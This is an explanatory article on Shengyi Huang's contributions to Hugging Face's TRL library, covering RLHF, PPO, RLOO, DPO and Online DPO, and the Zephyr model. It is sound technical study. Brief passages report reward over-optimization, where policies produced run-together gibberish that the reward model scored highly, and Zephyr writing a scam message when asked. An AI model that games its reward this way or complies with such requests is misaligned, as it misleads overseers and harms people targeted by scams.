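# Shengyi Huang's work on TRL and open post-training tools at Hugging Face

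## Huang, the TRL library and the basics of preference tuning

Shengyi Huang, who also goes by Costa, is a reinforcement learning engineer who writes open-source software for training AI models. Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. At Hugging Face, a company that hosts open machine-learning models and maintains many of the tools for building them, Huang helped to develop TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning), a free library for post-training language models. Post-training is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. Much of it is preference tuning, in which people or other AI models judge which of two or more responses is better, and the language model trains on those judgements.

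### From games to language models

Before working on language models, Huang studied game AI as a doctoral student in computer science at Drexel University. In one project, he trained agents to play a real-time strategy game on a machine with a single GPU and 16 GB of memory. He is also the main developer of CleanRL, a library that puts each reinforcement learning algorithm in a single file. This lets readers follow an algorithm from start to finish without searching through shared modules, but it also means that a lot of code is repeated across files.

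In 2022, Huang wrote "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization" with Rousslan Dossa, Antonin Raffin, Anssi Kanervisto and Weixun Wang for the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. The post lists the choices a programmer has to get right for PPO to work. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026), a study of seven open-source frameworks, cites it.

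By June 2024 Huang had his doctorate, and his GitHub profile listed his job as "RLHF @huggingface". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to score well on learned human preferences. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. Huang (2025) posted about "RL + LLM" work at Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. In May 2025 he announced small models in Ai2's OLMo family. His team had put them through two rounds of reinforcement learning, and it released the intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. His latest listed job is at Periodic Labs, a company building AI scientists and automated laboratories. Its 2025 launch page, *Accelerate science*, names him as a member of the founding team.

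### TRL and Huang's share in it

TRL began as Leandro von Werra's project. The repository dates from 27 March 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and in 2023 its address was still under von Werra's personal GitHub account. At the end of 2022, the library's main function was fine-tuning language models with PPO. *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a Hugging Face explainer from that December by Nathan Lambert, von Werra and two co-authors, named TRL as one of three main RLHF code bases written in PyTorch, the standard framework for programming neural networks. Another of the three, TRLX, had started as a copy of TRL.

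The library now covers many methods, each packaged as a trainer, a ready-made program to which the user gives a model, a dataset and some settings. The suggested citation on Hugging Face's *TRL* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists Huang seventh of nine authors, after von Werra, Younes Belkada, Lewis Tunstall, Edward Beeching, Tristan Thrush and Lambert, and before Kashif Rasul and Quentin Gallouédec. The citation is dated 2020, but that date is little guide to when each of them joined.

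Release notes are a better guide to who did what, because they attach a username to every change. Huang's is vwxyzjn. The main entries under that name are these:

- About June 2023: a small clean-up of the documentation in version 0.4.2, in the notes headed *QLoRA RLHF, SFT Trainer and RewardTrainer*.
- Mid-2023: a utility for Slurm, the job scheduler on many shared computing clusters, and automatic tags for training runs logged to the experiment tracker Weights & Biases. Both appear in NewReleases' *Patch release 1*, on a site that republishes release notes.
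- Mid-2023, version 0.5.0: a rework of gradient accumulation, which adds up the results of several small batches before each update and so saves memory. In the same release, as NewReleases' *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer* shows, Rasul contributed the trainer for direct preference optimization (DPO).
- Late 2023: an option to log reference responses during training, in a later set of notes on NewReleases.
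- Early 2024: repairs to the automated tests for the fine-tuning trainer, in NewReleases' *DPO important fixes*.
- About June 2024, version 0.9.3: the pull request "PPO / Reinforce Trainers", behind a new PPO trainer and a trainer for REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). Hugging Face also credits him in this release with a display of the reward model's predictions on test data.
- About the end of August 2024, version 0.10.1: the Online DPO trainer, a later refactoring of it and a simple worked example. Hugging Face's notes for that version credit Rasul and Tunstall with several follow-up fixes.

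Huang's work on TRL included both algorithms and infrastructure, but was mostly infrastructure until the middle of 2024. Gallouédec later removed the library's original PPO trainer and gave its name to the new one, which was at first called PPOv2, as recorded in NewReleases' *Major and breaking changes*.

Huang's connection with TRL's benchmark runs is less clear. PyPI lists openrlbenchmark, a package for comparing logged training runs, under his account. TRL depended on that package until Tunstall removed it for version 0.12, according to Safety's *Trl* page, another copy of the release notes. This suggests that TRL used his tooling, but doesn't establish that he ran the benchmarks himself.

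He also wrote about the work. His Hugging Face profile lists five articles from October 2023 to July 2024, starting with "The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO". Another, "Putting RL back in RLHF", came out in the same month as the RLOO trainer.

### RLHF in three steps

Huang tested the method behind most of these trainers on the TL;DR task, in which a model summarizes Reddit posts. The task is a popular test of RLHF methods, and OpenAI researchers used it in an influential 2020 study. Suppose a user writes several paragraphs about her flatmate, who has stopped paying rent. The landlord has written to them both, and she wonders whether to leave before the lease ends in March. One candidate summary reads "Flatmate stopped paying rent; should I move out before the lease ends in March?" Another invents an eviction and a lost job: "Landlord is evicting me because my flatmate lost his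 job."

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model trains on posts followed by human-written summaries, learning to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) of the summary. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, made one pass over 116,722 such examples. After this step the model produces text that looks like a summary, but it has not yet been trained to prefer the flatmate summary to the eviction one.

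Every example summary ends with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, the symbol a model uses to end a response. Examples in a batch must also be the same length, so the code adds padding tokens to the short ones and ignores the padding when it computes the error. A common shortcut is to use the EOS token as padding, but the code then ignores the real ending too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate padding token.

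The second step turns human judgements into a number. People compare pairs of summaries and mark the one they prefer. Why not ask for a score out of ten? Because, as Hugging Face's explainer points out, people differ in their values and their scores come out noisy and uncalibrated, whereas a choice between two texts is easier to compare across raters. The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. For a post $x$, a preferred summary $y_c$ and a rejected summary $y_r$, training minimizes

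$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the rater prefers the flatmate summary. If it scores 1.2 and the eviction summary 0.2, the difference is 1, the model's implied probability that the rater would choose as she did is about 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Swap the two scores and the probability falls to 27% while the loss rises to 1.31, so training pushes the scores apart in the right direction. Only the difference enters the formula. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing alone, and adding 100 to every summary of the same post would leave the loss where it was.

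In the third step, reinforcement learning, the language model goes back to work. It is now called the policy. It generates its own summaries of posts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring summaries more probable. The quantity it tries to raise, averaged over posts and over the policy's own responses, is

$$r(x,y) - \beta\, h(y), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

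Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. For a single response it can be positive or negative, but its average over responses sampled from the policy equals the divergence, which is never negative.

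The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. It was trained on a limited set of summaries, and its scores for text unlike them may be meaningless. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and the flatmate summary scores 1.2. If the policy has become about 55 times as likely as the reference model to produce it, the log-ratio is 4, the penalty is 0.2 and the net reward is 1.0. Now suppose the policy generates a garbled string that the reward model scores at 3.0, but which the reference model would almost never generate, so that the log-ratio is 50. The penalty is 2.5 and the net reward is 0.5, lower than the sensible summary's. With $\beta$ at zero, the garbled string would have the much higher reward, and Hugging Face's explainer warns that the policy can then produce gibberish that the reward model scores highly. If $\beta$ is too large, the policy barely changes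 from its starting point.

### Online and offline training, and how to keep score

The third step takes a lot of memory and computation. Huang and colleagues note that the program usually has to hold three or four models in GPU memory, and that it has to generate new text throughout training and run the reward model on it. These demands led researchers to look for methods that skip the generation.

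Online methods train on responses sampled from the current policy, while offline methods train on a dataset fixed beforehand. Standard DPO is offline. It takes the flatmate and eviction summaries as a ready-made pair and adjusts the policy directly, without a separate reward model. Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation groups its trainers this way, with PPO, RLOO and Online DPO under online methods and SFT and standard DPO under offline methods.

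The weakness of a fixed dataset is that other models wrote its responses. Huang and colleagues count 47 different pairings of the systems that produced the summaries in the TL;DR training comparisons. During training, a policy may stop inventing evictions and start leaving out the user's question, and the old pairs may hold few examples of that mistake. With an online method, the new mistake enters the training data as soon as the policy makes it. Whether training corrects it depends on the reward model, which in the standard recipe still comes from comparisons collected in advance, so "online" describes the responses and not necessarily the human judgements.

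Researchers often compare results by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response. Huang and colleagues used the human-written summaries as references and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, as the judge. If the judge picks the model's summary for 60 posts out of 100, the win rate is 60%. A win rate of 50% means the judge picks the model's summaries as often as the human-written ones. Win rates depend on the judge and the references, so those from different papers are seldom comparable.

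### Two meanings of "alignment"

Papers and documentation on preference tuning often call it "alignment". Hugging Face introduced Online DPO to TRL's users as "a new alignment method from DeepMind to boost the performance of LLMs", and Huang and colleagues describe DPO as an accessible alignment technique. An aligned model, in this sense, follows its users' intent and produces responses they like.

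AI safety researchers usually mean the more demanding goal of keeping capable AI systems safe and under human direction, even when a system could mislead the people checking it or resist their corrections. Preference tuning is relevant because it is one of the main ways to change how a model behaves. But a model can do very well in the first sense without being shown to meet the second. If the rater skims the post about the flat and picks the eviction summary because it is more dramatic, the reward model learns to score drama highly and the policy generates more of it. The win rate then goes up if the judge who computes it skims too.

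A careful reader can catch an error in a summary of a Reddit post in a minute. Huang and colleagues chose summarization partly for that reason, and gave 800 lines of generated code as an example of output that is hard to evaluate. The safety problem is worst when people cannot readily check the work, and a good score on TL;DR is only indirect evidence about such cases.

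## The PPO and RLOO trainers

Huang's June 2024 pull request added PPO and RLOO trainers to TRL for the third step of RLHF, in which the policy generates responses and a reward model scores them. Raw scores are hard to learn from because some prompts are easier than others. In a summarization task, for example, a score of 1.2 may be good for one post and poor for another. Both algorithms compare each score with an expected score. PPO trains a separate value model to predict the expected score, while RLOO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average score of the other responses.

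### One step of PPO

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, PPO came to dominate early large-scale RLHF because it could use a learned reward while controlling how far the policy drifted.

A step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates a response to each, and the program stores the probability that the policy gave to every token. The reward model scores each finished response once, at the EOS token. The reference model then processes the same text, and the program compares the two sets of probabilities to get a KL penalty for each token. Token $y_t$, which follows the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, earns

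$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A very short summary of the post about the flatmate might consist of the tokens "Rent", "unpaid" and EOS. If the reward model scores it 1.2, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the three log-ratios are 2, 1 and 1, the tokens' rewards are −0.10, −0.05 and 1.15, which add up to 1.0.

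Nearly all of that reward arrives at the end, so which tokens deserve the credit? This is the value model's job. Before each token, it predicts how much reward is still to come. Suppose it predicts 0.6 from the post alone, 0.5 after "Rent" and 0.9 after "unpaid". PPO turns these predictions into an advantage for each token, a measure of how much better things went than expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$$

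$V_t$ is the prediction before token $t$, and it is zero once the response has ended. The general formula also discounts later rewards, but RLHF code usually leaves that out. The three $\delta$ values are −0.20, 0.35 and 0.25. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the advantages are 0.36, 0.59 and 0.25, so the update makes all three tokens more likely.

The setting $\lambda$ controls how much PPO relies on the value model. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of "Rent" would be −0.20, and the update would discourage the opening word of a good summary only because the value model's prediction briefly fell. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the reward that followed minus the prediction, or 0.40. This removes the value model's bias, but the advantage then varies more between sampled responses.

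The last part of the step is the update. PPO maximizes, averaged over tokens,

$$\min\!\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability when the policy generated the response. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the usual value, a token that started at a probability of 0.30 and has a positive advantage gains nothing more once it reaches 0.36. If its advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.24. Clipping makes it safer to reuse a batch, and Huang and colleagues made four passes over each one before sampling again. The value model trains alongside, on the rewards that actually came in.

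The clip limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the current batch, and this limit resets with each new batch. Many small clipped steps could still take the policy far from where it began, so the KL penalty compares it with a frozen model throughout training.

PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. In *Lecture 4*, Lambert calculates that models with 7 billion parameters at 16-bit precision take about 14 GB each, or 56 GB in all. The gradients and optimizer state need additional memory.

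### Five details that matter in practice

These equations leave many decisions to the programmer. Lambert thinks the hardest bugs in this kind of training are silent, meaning the program runs normally but learns the wrong thing.

Huang had been cataloguing such problems since 2023. That October, Huang, Tianlin Liu and von Werra rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code and closely matched its learning curves on two tasks about the style of text. One obstacle was that PyTorch and TensorFlow place a small constant differently in the formula for Adam, the standard optimizer, so the same setting produces larger early updates in PyTorch. After two epochs, the PyTorch version was clipping 4.4 times as often as OpenAI's original. The three did not attempt to reproduce OpenAI's summarization results, because training was brittle and a run took almost four days and cost about $31 an hour.

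Huang led the "N+" paper on summarization the following year. TRL's rewritten PPO trainer, PPOv2, follows that paper's implementation, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation. Five of the paper's implementation details show what can go wrong.

The padding and end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens should be separate, because a model trained with one token for both never learns to stop. Sharing a token also damages the reward in the PPO step, because the reward model learned to score only at the EOS token. Its outputs elsewhere are meaningless and almost always negative. In one summary that ended "leave me alone?", the reward model's output was −3.93 at "me", while the valid score, at the EOS token, was 0.65.

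Some responses reach the length limit without producing an EOS token, and so have no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave them −1, which also discourages rambling. TRL's option instead subtracts a fixed amount from the reward model's score, and is off by default. If the reward model gave such a response a meaningless 3.0, the paper's rule would replace it with −1, while TRL with a penalty of 1 would reduce it to 2.0. This difference may seldom matter, because those meaningless scores are rarely positive.

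Both trainers turn off dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and often helps it generalize. With dropout on, two passes over the same text give different probabilities. A token might get 0.30 when the program records it and 0.22 a moment later, for a ratio of 0.73, which is outside the clipping range even though the policy has not changed. The KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason.

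The value model starts as a copy of the reward model, whose scores already roughly track the quality of a summary. If the value model's early predictions are bad, the advantages computed from them are bad too, and the policy's first updates are close to noise. Lambert mentions an alternative that takes less compute, starting from the SFT model with a random output layer, but says that this makes early training unstable.

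**Reward whitening.** This rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1 while keeping their average. OpenAI's code did it, and Huang and colleagues tested the effect. Summaries became shorter and won less often, but among summaries of similar length the models did about equally well with and without it. TRL leaves it off by default. (The paper's PPO also whitens the advantages, a separate step.)

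### Reproducing the TL;DR results

Huang and colleagues mainly tested whether their implementation could reproduce OpenAI's 2020 finding that summaries from RLHF-trained models improve as the models get larger. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. The learning rate was the same for SFT, the reward model and PPO, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate at each stage. Each PPO run covered a million sampled summaries, or more than eight passes over the posts. They used GPT-3.5 to judge the summaries.

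Win rates rose with model size. The best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of its comparisons, and both the 2.8B and 6.9B models beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model. The reward models also improved with size. They correctly predicted the rater's preferred summary 63% of the time at 1B and 69% at 6.9B, on a validation set with more varied summaries than the training data.

Two of the 1B runs scored higher than the others on the reward after the KL penalty, which is what PPO optimizes, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policy had begun to run its words together, in strings that began like "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". The two runs' KL divergences were around 50 and 85, so at the paper's $\beta$ of 0.05 the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward, but the reward model's scores were high enough to outweigh it.

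A weak reward model may partly explain the collapse. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than chance, compared with 77% at 6.9B. But this can't be the full explanation, since Huang and colleagues describe no such collapse in the other two 1B runs.

These failures also complicate some of TRL's debugging advice. Hugging Face tells users to watch the reward after the penalty, which should keep rising if training works as intended, but it also rose in the failed runs. Reading the generated text would have exposed the problem at once, and the trainer logs sample responses during training.

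Summary length also complicates the win rates. PPO's summaries were generally longer than the SFT model's, and longer summaries won more often. Arian Hosseini, a co-author, led an analysis that compared summaries of similar length relative to the human-written one, and PPO still beat SFT at every length. Length therefore doesn't fully explain PPO's advantage, though it probably inflates the headline number. GPT-3.5, the judge, may favor long summaries regardless of quality, or the longer ones may really be better. The judging criteria included accuracy, coverage and coherence, and coverage is easier to achieve with more words.

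### RLOO without a value model

In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued that much of PPO is unnecessary for language models. PPO, they said, suits policies that start out nearly random, where one bad update can be ruinous, but an SFT model is already competent and puts most of its probability on a few tokens. In the Llama model they examined, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 had over 90%. The reward got steadily worse as they lowered $\lambda$, which makes PPO rely more on the value model. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

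They also questioned the practice of treating each token as a separate action. The reward model judges only complete responses, so why not treat the whole response as one action? That leads back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that raises the log-probability of an action in proportion to its reward, usually minus some baseline. RLOO, which Wouter Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, takes the baseline from other responses to the same prompt. For $k$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$, each already including the KL penalty, the advantage and the gradient are

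$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

*Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), the Hugging Face article that introduced the RLOO trainer, uses an example in which the policy generates four summaries of one post, with rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8.

| Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | −4.00 |
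| 2 | 4.67 | −2.67 |
| 5 | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 5.33 |

The update makes the last two summaries more likely and the first two less likely. Leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient stays unbiased. With the plain average of 4, the advantages would be −3, −2, 1 and 4, which are three-quarters of those in the table, so the update would have the same direction but smaller steps.

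GRPO, a later method that has worked well for reasoning tasks, uses the plain average and then divides by the group's standard deviation, as Lambert explains.

RLOO has drawbacks too. It needs at least two responses per prompt, which takes extra sampling. It also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a summary is excellent except that it makes up an eviction, the update reinforces that error along with the rest. PPO's value model can in principle distinguish the error from the rest of the summary, but Ahmadian and colleagues found that this finer credit didn't help in their experiments.

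### Why the RLOO trainer uses PPO's loss

Shirin Yamani later refactored Huang's RLOO trainer, according to Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* documentation. The trainer reuses the PPO loss, which looks odd for an algorithm whose selling point is doing without PPO. The reason is a short piece of calculus. The gradient of the probability ratio is

$$\nabla_\theta \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

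On the first update after sampling, the policy has not changed, so the ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. PPO's gradient is then $A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the same as REINFORCE's. The launch post checks this in code on a choice between four tokens, where both losses give a gradient of 0.5246 for the chosen token and −0.1749 for each of the others. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same fact when it describes training with LOOP, a clipped relative of RLOO, and notes that the two are identical with one update per batch. Low-precision arithmetic, however, can push the ratio for a whole response so far from 1 that the clip cancels its gradient.

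The launch post's toy code has a sign error. For a three-token response with a score of 1.0, it computes log-ratios of −1.0, 0.1 and −0.3 and adds them to the score to get −0.2. The objective subtracts the KL term, so with $\beta$ at 1 the total should be 2.2. Adding the term would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. The 2023 post has the same error in its worked example, but the N+ paper and TRL's current RLOO documentation both subtract the term.

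### How well RLOO did

Hugging Face reported that RLOO used 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO, and ran twice as fast with 1B-parameter models and up to three times as fast with 6.9B-parameter models. RLOO removes the value model, which is one of PPO's four models and one of only two that are trained. Trained models also need memory for gradients and optimizer states, which usually take far more space than the weights, so by rough arithmetic, removing the value model should save nearly half the memory.

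To measure win rates, Hugging Face started from the N+ paper's SFT and reward models and used GPT-4 as the judge. At 1B parameters, RLOO won 40.1% of comparisons with the human-written summaries, compared with 21.3% for the SFT model. At 6.9B, with two responses per prompt, RLOO won 78.7%. Hugging Face noted that this beat the best figures in Ahmadian and colleagues' paper, which were 77.9% with four responses per prompt and 74.2% with two.

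Both teams name GPT-4 as the judge, but Hugging Face gives neither the version nor the prompt, so the judging may have differed. Ahmadian and colleagues told the judge that a good summary is "both precise and concise", which should favour shorter summaries than the N+ paper's prompt does. The teams also trained from different SFT and reward models. The 78.7% is a good sign that the trainer works, which is how Hugging Face presents it, but it doesn't show that TRL's version is better than the original.

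The published TL;DR win rates are easier to read with their judges beside them:

| Source | Size | Judge | SFT | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 6.9B | GPT-3.5 | – | nearly 80% (best run) | – |
| Hugging Face, PPO documentation | 1B | GPT-4o mini | 33.0% | 64.7% | – |
| Hugging Face, RLOO launch post | 1B | GPT-4 | 21.3% | – | 40.1% |
| Hugging Face, RLOO launch post | 6.9B | GPT-4 | – | – | 78.7% |
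| Ahmadian and colleagues | 6.9B | GPT-4 | – | 67.6% | 77.9% |

PPO leads RLOO by almost 25 points in the 1B rows, but a good part of that gap probably comes from the judge or its prompt. The same 1B SFT model, from the N+ paper, scored 33.0% in one test and 21.3% in the other. Hugging Face concluded from tests with GPT-4 that RLOO is competitive with PPO.

Ahmadian and colleagues made a stronger claim, that RLOO beats PPO, and they did compare the two under the same judge. I'd trust the direction of the gap they found more than its size.

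Their PPO baseline may have been weak. On a dialogue dataset, with a Llama model, PPO's win rate was 32.0% and RLOO's was 64.1%, but PPO's responses averaged only about 16 tokens to RLOO's 61, and the judge was asked to pick the more helpful response. They also tried fewer learning rates for PPO than for RLOO. They did not study over-optimization of the reward model, which ruined two of Huang's 1B runs, so their results don't show whether RLOO is any less prone to it.

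## Zephyr and the Online DPO trainer

PPO and RLOO need a reward model and new responses throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs neither, so it takes much less compute. At Hugging Face, Huang co-authored the paper on Zephyr, a chat model trained with ordinary DPO, and helped write TRL's Online DPO trainer, which generates new responses during training as PPO and RLOO do.

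### The DPO loss

DPO has the same goal as the third step of RLHF, to maximize the reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward function $r$, that problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice, but solving for the reward shows a way around it:

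$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, and the reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two scores. So $Z(x)$ cancels, and substituting the policy for the reward model gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_c) - h(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

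Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to produce the response $y$. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the response's implicit reward. The loss subtracts the implicit reward of the rejected response $y_r$ from that of the preferred response $y_c$, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into the probability that a rater would choose $y_c$.

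For the two summaries of the flatmate post, the reference model might assign a log-probability of −20 to the good one and −22 to the one that invents an eviction. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the implied probability that the good summary is preferred is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the policy's log-probabilities might be −18 and −27. The log-ratios are then 2 and −5, and multiplying them by a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.5. The difference of 0.7 implies a probability of 67%, and the loss falls to 0.40.

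Suppose the log-probabilities had gone to −21 and −30 instead. The log-ratios would be −1 and −8. Their difference would be the same, and so would the loss, even though the policy had become less likely to write the good summary. This happens often. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, DPO usually works by making rejected responses less likely rather than making preferred ones more likely. When Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the TL;DR comparisons, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses generally fell.

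The setting $\beta$ determines how far the policy has to move. An implied probability of 73% requires a reward difference of 1, so the log-ratios must differ by 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only by 2 when $\beta$ is 0.5. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Hugging Face credits TRL's DPO trainer to Rasul, with a later refactoring by Gallouédec.

### Zephyr-7B

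*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, October 2023) used DPO to turn a small open model into a chatbot without any human annotation. Other AI models supplied both the example responses and the preference judgements, an approach called distillation.

The team started from Mistral 7B, then the strongest open base model of its size. For SFT they used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They first trained on all of it, and the resulting model capitalized words incorrectly and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

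The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four model responses each, all rated by GPT-4. The team used the response with the highest average rating as the preferred one. They picked the rejected one at random from the other three, because always taking the worst would have made the pairs less varied and too easy. They trained with TRL, and a run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

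Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates answers to two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Meta's Llama2-Chat-70B, which is ten times Zephyr's size and was trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-4 scored 8.99, and Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models at math and coding.

The team trained Mistral 7B in four ways to find out which steps mattered. The second column of results is from AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

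| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO on its own failed because the model never properly learned the chat format. It could answer a question correctly and then keep producing the markers that separate speakers' turns. More surprisingly, imitating the best UltraFeedback responses (third row) made the model worse, while DPO on the same dataset raised its MT-Bench score. The improvement seems to have come from the comparison with a rejected response.

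In the table, the gain from DPO is large on MT-Bench but only 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, where each score has a standard error of about 1.2, though Tunstall and colleagues describe both gains as large. The released model scored higher on AlpacaEval, at 90.6%, after three passes over the preference data instead of one. It had overfitted, ranking the training pairs perfectly after the first pass, but its benchmark scores kept improving. In the team's own comparison, one pass of SFT and three of DPO did best on MT-Bench, so the model's 7.34 on that benchmark may be slightly inflated.

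A more serious problem is that GPT-4 both rated the training responses and marked the test. The team acknowledge that GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it, as well as long answers that may be wrong. Some of Zephyr's lead over Llama2-Chat-70B could therefore come from matching GPT-4's preferences. Results on tests with fixed answers are more mixed. Llama2-Chat-70B scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, by 69.8 to 61.4, while Zephyr scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, by 57.4 to 44.9.

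Zephyr was also "aligned" only for helpfulness. The team say they did not consider safety, including whether the model gives harmful answers or illegal advice. When they asked the DPO model for a scam text message, it wrote one promising a free iPhone in return for bank details, with a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes. They thought adding adversarial examples to the DPO step would probably help.

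Tunstall and Beeching led the project as equal contributors. Huang is seventh of the paper's fourteen authors. The paper doesn't list what each author did, so no specific part of Zephyr can be attributed to him.

The team published the code, the full settings and tutorials in the Alignment Handbook, a public GitHub repository. TRL provides a general-purpose DPO trainer, and the Handbook specifies which datasets to use with it, in what order and with what settings. These choices affect the result. For example, after more than one pass of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse.

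### How Online DPO works

Zephyr's preference pairs came from other models and stayed fixed while Zephyr trained. In early 2024, Shangmin Guo and colleagues proposed addressing this by keeping the DPO loss but having the policy generate both responses during training. The TRL version, which Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer* documentation credits to Michael Noukhovitch, Huang, Gallouédec and Beeching, is now in the library's experimental module.

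The user supplies only prompts. For each one, the trainer does the following:

1. The policy samples two responses.
2. A reward model scores both, or a judge (another AI model that compares them directly) picks the better one. Guo and colleagues used a language model as the judge.
3. The winner becomes $y_c$ and the loser $y_r$.
4. The trainer computes the DPO loss on this pair and updates the policy, which then writes the next responses.

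The method is closer to RLOO than its name suggests. With two responses per prompt, both algorithms push the policy along the same line, towards one response and away from the other:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$$

RLOO's update is proportional to the difference between the two rewards, so a near-tie hardly changes the policy. Online DPO uses only the order of the rewards, so scores of 1.2 and 1.1 produce the same label as scores of 1.2 and −3.0. The size of its update depends on how strongly the policy already favours the winner. This makes the scale of the reward model's scores irrelevant, but a pair the reward model can barely separate counts as much as an obvious one.

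When Online DPO uses a judge, the rewards for both the chosen and the rejected responses can rise without the responses getting better, though Hugging Face tells users that such a rise is a sign of improvement. A judge gives no scores, so the graph shows implicit rewards. Their average over the policy's own responses is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, so they tend to rise whenever the policy moves away from its starting point.

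### The TL;DR benchmark

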